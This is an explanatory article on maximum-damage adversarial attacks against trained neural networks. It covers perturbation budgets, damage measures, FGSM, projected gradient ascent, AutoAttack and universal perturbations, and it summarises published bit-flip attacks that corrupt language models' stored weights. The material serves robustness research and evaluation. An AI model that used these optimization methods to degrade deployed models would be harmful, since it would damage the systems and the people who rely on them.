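# Maximum-damage attacks on trained neural networks

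## What is a maximum-damage attack?

A maximum-damage attack is a change to the inputs or stored parameters of a trained neural network, chosen within a fixed limit to make the network's output as bad as possible. The change could be a faint pattern laid over a photograph given to an image classifier, or a few altered numbers in the file that holds a language model. Researchers mostly use such attacks to estimate how badly a network can perform at worst, whereas testing with random noise shows roughly how it performs under ordinary disturbance. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) justify studying attackers who know everything about a network on the grounds that the harm such attackers cause is an empirical upper bound on the harm to expect.

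### The network and the attacker

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The parameters θ, often millions or billions of numbers, determine how the network turns x into an output. A classifier's output is a list of scores, one for each class. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code, so if the input is an image, the output is another image.

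Training sets the parameters θ by adjusting them step by step to lower the loss L, an error score that is higher when the output is worse. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter or input value changes. Training uses the gradient to lower the loss, but an attacker can also use it to raise the loss.

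The attacker's change is called the perturbation, written δ when it changes an input and a when it changes the parameters. A norm measures its size. If an attacker raises one pixel by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) is 0.7, the L2 norm (the straight-line length) is 0.5 and the L∞ norm (the largest single change) is 0.4. Some papers also limit the number of entries that change, which they label L0.

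Most of this work assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters and can therefore compute gradients. One exception, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025), considers an attacker who can read and overwrite the stored parameters but has no data and, in the strictest version, never runs the network.

### The general form

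Let S be the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, and D the damage measure, the number that the attacker tries to raise. For an attack on an input, the problem is:

maximize D(δ) over all δ in S

Two choices of D are common. One compares the perturbed output with the true label y:

D(δ) = L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

The other compares it with the network's own output on the clean input:

D(δ) = ‖f(x + δ; θ) − f(x; θ)‖

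The label version measures the network's error on the perturbed input, while the clean-output version measures how much the perturbation changes the output. If the network was already wrong about x, a perturbation that corrects the mistake scores high on change but low on error. The clean-output version needs no label, which is convenient for networks whose outputs are images.

*Training Image Derivatives* (2023) measures damage in a less common way, by comparing the perturbed output with the correct answer for the perturbed input. It deals with networks that estimate continuous quantities from images. A small change to an image can change the true value of the quantity, and a network whose output changes with it has made no error. Comparing with the clean output would count that change as damage.

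*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known formula whose inner part is the input form with the loss as D. For each example, the inner part finds the δ in S that gives the highest loss. The outer part looks for parameters θ that keep the average of those highest losses low, which is a way to train robust networks. The paper describes the inner problem, where θ is fixed, as "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network".

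For an attack on the parameters, x stays as it is and θ changes:

maximize, over all a in S, the average of L(f(x; θ + a), y) over a dataset

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, measure damage as the rise in loss over the unchanged network. The unchanged network's loss does not depend on a, so subtracting it does not change which a is best.

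An attacker who perturbs inputs can usually choose a separate δ for each image, so the damage over a dataset is an average of maxima. An attacker who perturbs parameters has to choose a single perturbation a for all the data, so the damage is the maximum of an average. The damage is also the maximum of an average when an input attacker looks for a single "universal" δ that works on many inputs.

Attacks that change stored bits fit the same form, with a different S. A computer stores each parameter as a string of bits, and the attacker may flip at most k bits. Flipping the sign bit of a parameter θᵢ changes it to −θᵢ, so the perturbation is −2θᵢ at that position and zero elsewhere. S is then a finite set of possible changes rather than a continuous region around θ.

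### Why there has to be a budget

Without a limit on the perturbation, the problem is trivial. Suppose a network outputs 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the damage is the distance that the output moves. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) moves the output by |3δ₁ + 4δ₂|. The attacker can make this distance as large as they like by increasing δ₁ or δ₂, so there is no maximum.

If the perturbation's L2 norm can be at most 1, the most damaging perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), and the damage is 5. If the L∞ norm can be at most 1, the attacker can change both inputs by 1, and the damage is 7. If the L1 norm can be at most 1, the attacker does best by changing only the second input, and the damage is 4. The network is the same in all three cases, so a figure for "maximum damage" means little without the norm and its limit.

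Some damage measures have a limit. Accuracy, for instance, cannot fall below zero. An attacker who can change parameters without restriction learns nothing by reaching that limit, because overwriting enough parameters makes any network fail. Sun and colleagues rule out such trivial corruption by restricting the perturbation to a set S, which fixes its norm at a small value ε and caps the number of parameters that may change.

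For labelled inputs, the budget is also meant to keep the label true. If the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a network that answers "dog" is right, but the formula still counts an error because y is still "cat". For images, Mądry and colleagues choose S to capture perceptual similarity. They use an L∞ limit as their working version and accept that better notions of similarity are needed. Many restrictions don't involve norms. Demontis and colleagues add a range for each value, so that pixels stay between 0 and 255, and they point out that someone disguising malware has to keep the program working. For stored bits, the limit reflects what an intruder could plausibly alter unnoticed, which Galil and colleagues take to be a handful of flips.

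The size of the budget also determines whether an experiment can detect differences between cases. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) tested whether the same attack does more harm to pictures of some groups of people than of others. A very low budget left some pictures unharmed and an extreme one harmed every picture, so neither was useful for comparing groups. The researchers chose a budget by trial, at a level where the perturbations were plainly visible. That seems reasonable for ranking groups, but their results are not evidence about imperceptible attacks.

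### After training, not during it

In the definition, "trained" means that the attack begins after θ has its final values. Inserting bad examples into the training data is a different kind of attack, called data poisoning. To evaluate a poisoned example, the attacker has to work out which parameters training would produce from it, so one optimization problem is nested inside another. According to Demontis and colleagues, this is why poisoning attacks are harder to derive than attacks on the inputs of a trained network, which the security literature calls evasion attacks.

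Attacks on parameters are harder to classify as training-time or deployment-time attacks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places an attacker's control over the parameters under "model poisoning", a type of training-time attack, and gives malicious code from a supplier as one example. Flipping a few bits in the memory of a trained network does not fit this category well, since no training follows. Sun and colleagues list training-data poisoning alongside bit flips and compression as ways that parameters can become corrupted. Their formula, however, adds a perturbation to parameters that are already trained, so it counts as a maximum-damage attack whatever might cause the change in practice.

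### The name and its relatives

The term has no single standard definition. The phrase "maximum damage" comes from research on variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are autoencoders with a random code. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021, first posted in July 2020) presented it as the name of a new attack. Earlier attacks on VAEs were typically targeted. The attacker chose a different image and looked for a perturbation that made the VAE produce it. Camuto and colleagues wanted an untargeted attack that spoils the reconstruction as much as possible, whatever image results.

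Researchers attacking variational autoencoders (VAEs) thought in terms of how far the reconstruction moved because there is no clear point at which such an attack succeeds. With a classifier, one can ask whether an attack worked, since the answer switches from one class to another at some point. Any change to a VAE's input moves the reconstruction a little, and even an unchanged input gives slightly different reconstructions from one run to the next because the code is random.

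Later papers kept the name but changed the formula. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) added an L2 budget to the definition, whereas the original had capped the norm only in its experiments. They also compared two random reconstructions, while the original had measured the distance from a fixed one. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues cited the original attack in 2024 but maximized the distance between the two codes under an L∞ budget, expecting this to make the reconstruction worse. They then reported damage as the distance between reconstructions, which their attack did not directly maximize.

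A year later, the same group published a formula called the "maximum-damage criterion" in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025). The attack maximizes the distance between codes multiplied by the distance between outputs. Using the product is meant to help the search, which can stall when it relies on the output distance alone. However, the perturbation with the largest product does not necessarily damage the output most.

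Similar wording for attacks on parameters comes from research on pruning, which means deleting the parameters a network can best do without. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues published a pruning method called Optimal Brain Damage. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) applied the brain-damage image to attacks on stored parameters, and Galil and colleagues followed with "Maximal Brain Damage". They also take the scores that pruning researchers use to find unimportant parameters and use them to find the important ones. "Maximal" describes their aim, but their method chooses which bits to flip by a rule of thumb and does not solve the maximization problem. Their stated objective also includes keeping the number of flips as small as possible.

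Many papers use the same formulation under another name or without naming it. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) introduces it only while describing projected gradient descent, a standard search method. The most common label is probably "untargeted attack", but that term describes a goal without specifying how far to pursue it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines an untargeted adversarial example as any perturbed input within the budget that the network gets wrong, and separately gives maximizing the loss as a common way to look for one. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises that of a wrong class to 0.6. The attack has already succeeded under this definition, but a maximum-damage attacker would keep trying to lower the correct class's probability, for example to 0.01.

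*AttackBench* (2024) and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) use the term "fixed-budget" attacks, in contrast to minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The sign of the loss can differ between papers' formulas. In *AttackBench*, the attacker minimizes a loss defined by the attacker's goal, so a low value is bad for the network.

Demontis and colleagues use "maximum-confidence" for attacks that make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer. They work with two classes, where this is the same as making the probability of the right answer as low as possible. With a thousand classes the two goals can differ, because the probability taken from the correct class may be spread over many wrong ones, giving a high loss without high confidence in any class.

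Sun and colleagues call the parameter perturbation that solves the problem the "optimal parameter corruption", and *Training Image Derivatives* uses "optimal adversarial attack" for inputs. The term "maximum loss attack" sounds closest to "maximum damage" but may be the most misleading. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, course slides from Purdue University, summarizes it as maximizing the training loss within a limit on the perturbation. However, the formula on the slides maximizes the score of one chosen class minus the highest score among the others. This makes it a targeted attack, which pushes the network toward a particular answer rather than maximizing its loss on the true one.

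## How is the damage measured?

Which perturbation is worst can depend on how damage is measured. For a classifier, researchers usually measure the loss, the margin or the accuracy. For other networks, they may measure the distance between two images, the perplexity of a text, an agent's reward or the computation time.

### Loss, margin and accuracy

A classifier converts its score zₖ for each class k into a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The usual loss, −log p for a true class with probability p, goes by the name of cross-entropy. It has no upper limit, because p can come as close to zero as the attacker can push it. The margin compares the true class y with its best rival:

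M = (highest zₖ among the wrong classes) − z_y

A positive margin means that the classifier is wrong. Some papers use the opposite sign.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right. It is the easiest of the three measures to interpret, but it is nearly useless for guiding a search. If a small change to an image lowers the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.89, the classifier is still right and the accuracy stays the same. Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes the true one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. Attackers therefore search with a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, and report the resulting accuracy.

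Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution works better for training than for attacking. Cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the classification error. Training that makes the cross-entropy small therefore makes the error small too, but an attack can raise the cross-entropy without causing any errors. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.0015 and every other class with 0.001 or less. The answer is still correct, although the loss is 6.5. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

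The margin doesn't have this problem. Robey and colleagues prove that if any perturbation within the budget causes an error, the one with the largest margin does. Finding it requires a separate search against each rival class, so 999 searches in this example. The guarantee holds only if the searches find the true maximum, which they may not.

### An example with three inputs

With only two classes, the loss on a single input rises whenever the margin does, so the same perturbation is worst by both measures. With several inputs, though, both can rank attacks differently from accuracy. Suppose a binary classifier has a loss of 0.1 on each of three inputs. Any loss above about 0.69 means a wrong answer, because the true class's probability is then below one half. Attack A raises one loss to 20 and leaves the other two at 0.1, which causes one error. Attack B raises all three to 1, which causes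 three errors but a lower total loss.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Worse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 6.7 | 1.0 | A |
| Mean margin | 5.2 | 0.5 | A |
| Accuracy | 67% | 0% | B |
| Mean of a bounded loss, (1 − p²)/2 | 0.23 | 0.43 | B |

A loss of 20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion. Lowering p from 0.01 to that level adds about 15 to the loss, but the answer was already wrong at 0.01. If every mistake is equally harmful, B clearly does more damage. A might do more damage if people check the classifier's hesitant answers and act directly on its confident ones.

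The attacker faces this trade-off only when the same perturbation must apply to all three inputs, as a change to the parameters does. An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each input can use attack A on the first and attack B on the other two. The losses are then 20, 1 and 1, which is at least as damaging as either attack alone on every measure.

Even with separate perturbations, loss and accuracy can rank two classifiers' robustness differently. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that the only losses that always give the same ranking as accuracy under attack are rescaled versions of the right-or-wrong count, with an optional constant for each label. This rules out every smooth loss. They also prove that a classifier that is wrong on nearly everything under attack can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one the attack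 never fools. Those classifiers were constructed for the proof, but the researchers also compared one trained image classifier with eight others. In one of these comparisons, the network with the higher accuracy under attack also had the higher loss.

### Many outputs from one input

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. An attacker has to change the classes of 100,000 or more pixels with one perturbation, so attacking a single image poses the same problem as attacking the three inputs above.

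Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* why cross-entropy works badly here. Its gradient is largest for pixels that the network already gets wrong, so the search mostly increases the loss on those pixels instead of changing the ones that are still right. One of their remedies is a masked loss, which counts a pixel's cross-entropy only while the network classifies that pixel correctly.

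Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace cross-entropy with a family of losses that have an upper limit:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q), with q below 1

Setting q to −1 gives the bounded loss in the table above. Matyasko and colleagues tested this loss on a network trained to resist attacks, which labelled 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean photographs. With an L∞ budget of 12/255 of the brightness range, maximizing cross-entropy lowered the accuracy to 52.4%, and maximizing the bounded loss lowered it to 31.5%. Both attacks used the same network, budget and number of search steps, so about 21 percentage points of apparent robustness came from a poor choice of objective. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early attacks of this kind led researchers to believe, wrongly, that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers. No single value of q was best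 for every network and budget.

Which attack does the most damage also depends on the measure. Many segmentation researchers prefer mean intersection over union (mIoU) to accuracy. For each class, they divide the number of pixels correctly assigned to it by the number that belong to it or are assigned to it, then average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. mIoU depends on all the test images together, so Croce and colleagues couldn't attack it one image at a time. They attacked an upper bound on it instead, which is sound because the attacker wants the score to fall. At the same 12/255 budget, their attack on accuracy left 31.5% accuracy and 10.3% mIoU, while the one aimed at mIoU left 36.9% accuracy and 6.7% mIoU.

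### Distance from the clean output

*SegPAR* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the predicted class of each pixel. The attack maximizes the share of pixels whose predicted class differs from the network's prediction on the clean image, and the paper uses the true labels only in the final evaluation. If the network was mostly right on the clean image, most changes are errors, so its clean predictions are a close substitute for the true labels.

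For networks that output images, the distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ depends on the number of pixels and the range of pixel values, so a distance of 10 may be severe for one network and trivial for another.

Comparing an autoencoder with a classifier is harder still. In *Learning from Attacks*, for example, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) perturbed images to fool a classifier and then gave the same images to a VAE. They report that the classifier's accuracy fell from about 80% to 0.17%, while the VAE's loss rose by at most 16%. They concluded that such attacks easily destroy a classifier but have relatively little effect on a reconstruction network.

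The results list two unlabelled accuracies for each case, and the 80% and 0.17% figures seem to come from different accuracies. At a budget of 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1, one accuracy fell from 99.80% to 0.17% and the other from 81.15% to 10.27%. The 16% rise in the VAE's loss occurred at a far larger budget of 0.8.

The experiment is weak evidence that VAEs are robust, mainly because the perturbations were designed to attack the classifier. When Zheng and colleagues aimed perturbations at the VAE, its loss rose by 61% at the 0.8 budget. Their loss also compares the reconstruction with the perturbed image, so it doesn't penalize a VAE for copying the perturbation into its output. And there is no obvious way to compare a percentage rise in loss with a fall in accuracy.

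### Any bad output or a chosen one

The measures so far are untargeted. For a targeted attack that aims at an output t, the measure becomes:

D(δ) = −L(f(x + δ), t)

*The Attack Generator*, by Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, describes several kinds of target for an attack on a car's camera system. The attacker might want the network to report the same empty street whatever the camera sees, or to keep its output the same except that the pedestrians disappear. The attacker can also choose how widely the perturbation should work, for instance on one image, on all snowy days or nearly everywhere, and would then average D over the matching images.

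Deleting the pedestrians changes few pixels, so accuracy and distance would hardly change. It could still be more dangerous than scrambling the whole image, which another part of the car might detect. "Maximum damage" always means the maximum of a particular formula, which may not measure the harm people care about.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) draws a related distinction between integrity violations, where something gets past a system that otherwise works normally, and availability violations, where legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. Untargeted attacks on stored parameters mostly violate availability. *TFL* (2026) notes that existing bit-flip attacks on language models are mainly untargeted. The meaning of "targeted" varies in this literature, and Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on particular inputs or users, regardless of which wrong answer the system gives.

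### Perplexity and fluency

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts a given text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th token after seeing the earlier ones. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

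Perplexity is the exponential of the mean cross-entropy, so on a given text the same perturbation maximizes both, but the numbers look very different. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 19.5 for an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 550,000 after an earlier bit-flip attack called GenBFA. This corresponds to a rise in mean cross-entropy from 3.0 to 13.2.

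An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has a reason to keep perplexity low, because a model with very high perplexity tends to write gibberish. Xu and colleagues therefore minimized the sum of the perplexity and the squared total probability of the important words in the model's original answers, such as "Everest" in an answer about the tallest mountain. After 50 bit flips, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. Fluency, which another language model rated out of 100, fell only from 66.0 to 61.1. GenBFA brought both accuracy and fluency to zero.

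GenBFA did more damage by all these measures. Fluent wrong answers may still do more harm in practice, because a user who sees gibberish knows something has broken.

### Accuracy below chance level

Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) report that flipping a single bit reduced some language models to 0% accuracy, both on a four-choice exam (chance level 25%) and on a two-choice test (chance level 50%). They evaluated each attack on 100 examples. Random guessing would get all 100 four-choice questions wrong only about three times in ten trillion attempts, so it doesn't explain the 0% score.

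A broken model that scores 0% on a multiple-choice test is much more likely to have stopped producing answers in the expected form than to be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them. Guo and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, so gibberish scores zero. Other tests force a choice by taking whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so the same model would probably score near 25%. A gap between 0% and 25% may therefore reflect the scoring rule more than the amount of damage. It would help if researchers also reported how many outputs were valid answers and the accuracy among those.

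If a binary classifier has 0% accuracy but its outputs are still valid, they contain all the information about the labels, because reversing every answer would give 100%. Attack B in the three-input example has this effect. A classifier at chance level, by contrast, may have lost that information.

### Lost reward

A reinforcement-learning agent takes a series of actions and receives a reward rₜ after each step t. The natural damage measure is the reward that it loses over an episode, such as one game:

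D = (average of Σ rₜ without the attack) − (average of Σ rₜ under the attack)

An attacker could instead count how often the agent takes a different action, but some wrong actions do far more damage than others. Suppose a robot earns one point for each of 100 steps, and the episode ends early if it falls down the stairs. If one changed action makes it fall at step 10, it loses 90 points, whereas changing its action at 30 harmless moments may not lower its score at all.

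Each action also affects what the agent observes next, so the attacker can't find the worst perturbation for each step separately, as they can for each image given to a classifier. A perturbation that causes no immediate damage may lead the agent to a state where it is much more vulnerable.

### Computing time and energy

An attack can do harm even if every answer stays correct, by making the network slower or more expensive to run. The damage measure is then the time or energy used. For a language model, the number of tokens it writes is a reasonable substitute, because each token normally requires another pass through the network. This count changes in whole steps, as accuracy does, so an attacker who needs a smooth measure can use the probability of the token that ends an answer and try to lower it.

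*BitHydra* (2025) flips bits to make language models keep generating text. In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, it chose the bits using only four sample prompts, and the altered model reached the 2,048-token limit on all 100 test prompts. No other perturbation could have scored higher by this measure, so this is one of the few cases where the maximum damage is known exactly. An accuracy test could miss this harm completely if a model gave the right answer first and then kept generating text.

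## How is the worst change to an input found?

Finding the exact worst perturbation for a deep network usually takes far too much computation, so attackers use the gradient to search for one that does a lot of damage. Most of their methods build on a simple approximation of the loss.

### A straight-line approximation

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at the clean input x. If the perturbation δ is small, the loss changes roughly in proportion to it:

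L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can't change L(x), so the best perturbation makes the rest of the sum as large as possible within the budget ε.

If the budget limits the L∞ norm, the attacker can choose each entry δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive, and at δᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. The solution is therefore

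δ = ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

If the budget limits the L2 norm, the sum equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between g and δ. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and uses the whole budget:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

With an L2 limit of ε, the worst change raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With an L1 limit, the worst change alters only the entry with the largest absolute gradient. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) lists the solutions for the L∞, L2 and L1 limits. For the network that outputs 3x₁ + 4x₂, with a limit of 1, these solutions give the damages of 7, 5 and 4 from the earlier example.

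The L∞ solution is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as an attack on neural networks that takes little computation, since it needs only one gradient per input. They tested it on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a budget of 0.25, one of their networks got 89.4% of the perturbed digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph, they changed the answer of a much larger network with a budget of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

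The best direction for the change depends on which norm limits its size. When Huang and colleagues compared attacks on MNIST at equal L2 norm, the sign method lowered accuracy much less than the L2 solution did, as expected from the derivation. The sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, so under an L2 limit it uses much of the allowed change on pixels that barely affect the loss.

### A linear example

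Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the weighted inputs and a constant to get a score, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive. A clean photograph of a cat has a score of 2. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.05.

To lower the score, the attacker moves every input by 0.05 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. Each of these moves lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but there are 10,000 of them:

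worst change = ε‖w‖₁ = 0.05 × 100 = 5

The score falls from 2 to −3, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat". If it converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.88 to 0.05, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 3.05.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why small perturbations can have such large effects. If the weights have an average size m and each input can change by at most ε, the score can change by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs n. With 100 inputs and weights of the same average size, the worst change would be 0.05. Random noise of the same size on the 10,000 inputs would hardly move the score, because most of the small changes would cancel out.

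An L2 limit of 0.05 would also make the attack nearly harmless. The weights have an L2 norm of 1, so the worst change would again be only 0.05.

One step is enough here because the gradient of the score is the same everywhere, so the straight-line approximation of the score is exact for any budget. The loss is a curved function of the score, but it always rises as the score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves more generally that for a linear score passed through any function that never decreases, the worst perturbation shifts the score by ε times the "dual" norm of the weights. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

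Goodfellow and colleagues tried the exact attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers had already shown in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter.

### Why one step is not enough for a deep network

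The gradient of a deep network's loss changes as the attacker changes the input. Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then respond in proportion to it. Changing the network's input switches some of these units on and others off, and the gradient changes each time.

Suppose increasing one pixel's value raises the loss by 1 per unit for the first 0.02 and lowers it by 2 per unit after that. The gradient at the clean image is positive, so with a budget of 0.05 the sign method increases the pixel by the full 0.05. The loss rises by 0.02 and then falls by 0.06, so it ends 0.04 below its starting value. An attacker who took smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one would stay close to 0.02, where the loss is higher.

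How much more damage several steps do than one depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues report that with small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to do about as well as many. With larger budgets the difference can be considerable. They tested a defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 of the brightness range. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty.

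### Projected gradient ascent

The standard method with many steps is projected gradient ascent. Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. It works as follows:

1. **Start.** Set δ to zero or to a random point within the budget.
2. **Step.** Compute the gradient g at the perturbed input x + δ and move a short distance α in the best direction according to the straight-line approximation. For an L∞ budget, add α · sign(g) to δ. For an L2 budget, add α · g/‖g‖₂.
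3. **Project.** If δ is now outside the budget, replace it with the nearest point inside. For L∞, this means cutting every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, it means shrinking δ to length ε. With images, the attacker also has to keep every pixel between black and white.
4. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2 until a fixed number of steps is up, and keep the δ that gave the highest loss.
5. **Restart.** Run the whole search again from other random points, and keep the best result.

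With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, the change to a pixel whose gradient stays positive grows to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.06, which the projection cuts back to 0.05. If the gradient at the new image is negative for that pixel, the next step reduces the change to 0.03, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

An attacker who only wants errors can stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, which saves a lot of computation.

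The search can end at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher point exists elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by running the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, almost perpendicular to one another, but the losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, though isolated higher maxima could still exist.

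Restarts still made the attack more effective. On a defended MNIST network, a 100-step search reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with 20. The additional images probably failed because a small difference in loss can be enough to change the network's answer.

The step size is also hard to choose. Large steps repeatedly jump over maxima, and very small ones may not get far. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the budget. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. The early steps therefore explore the whole budget, and the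 later ones refine the best point found.

### What the choice of loss changes

In a deep network with many classes, cross-entropy and the margin have different gradients and so lead the search to different places.

When a classifier is very confident in the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero. This gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight is p − 1 for the true class, where p is that class's probability, and pᵢ for every other class i, so all the weights are close to zero when p is close to 1. Suppose the scores for three classes are 10, 8 and 4, and the first class is correct. Then p is about 0.88, and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it brings p so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient becomes zero and the search never leaves its starting point,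 though the classifier is no more robust than before.

The margin still has a gradient in this case. Croce and Hein divided the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. They call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" means the scores. In the example, the DLR is (8 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −1/3, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

They compared these losses on 43 defended networks. This table shows the average accuracy that remained under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

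| Loss | PGD with a fixed step size | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to either of the other two lowered average accuracy by at least four percentage points, whereas the better step sizes lowered it by at most two. The loss may matter very little on a single network, however. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps using the margin loss left 46.8% accuracy, about the same as 20 steps using cross-entropy.

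### AutoAttack

Since no single search works best on every network, Croce and Hein combined four into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are Auto-PGD searches. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted version of DLR and tries nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where the gradient is zero or misleading.

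A classifier counts as correct on an image only if all four attacks fail on it. This works for measuring damage by accuracy, but it shows little about how high an attack could push the loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Many researchers had evidently tested their defences with searches that were too weak. AutoAttack is harder to run badly because it has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein presented it as a minimum test for any new defence, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe it as the de facto standard.

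### One perturbation for many inputs

An attacker may want a single perturbation that works on many inputs, for instance a pattern that they can add to any photograph without computing anything new. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) writes the objective as the average loss over n inputs:

maximize (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

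To find one perturbation for many inputs, the attacker can run the same search on their average loss, whose gradient is the average of the inputs' gradients. The damage is usually lower than with separate perturbations, because the gradients point in different directions. Suppose one input has the gradient (1, 3) and another has (−2, 1). Separate sign steps would raise their losses by about 4ε and 3ε. The average gradient is (−0.5, 2), so the shared step is (−ε, ε), which raises the losses by about 2ε and 3ε.

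In a linear classifier with two classes, the same perturbation is worst for every input of a given class. A perturbation that lowers one cat photograph's score from 2 to −3 also lowers every other photograph's score by 5. For photographs without a cat, this makes the classifier more certain of the right answer.

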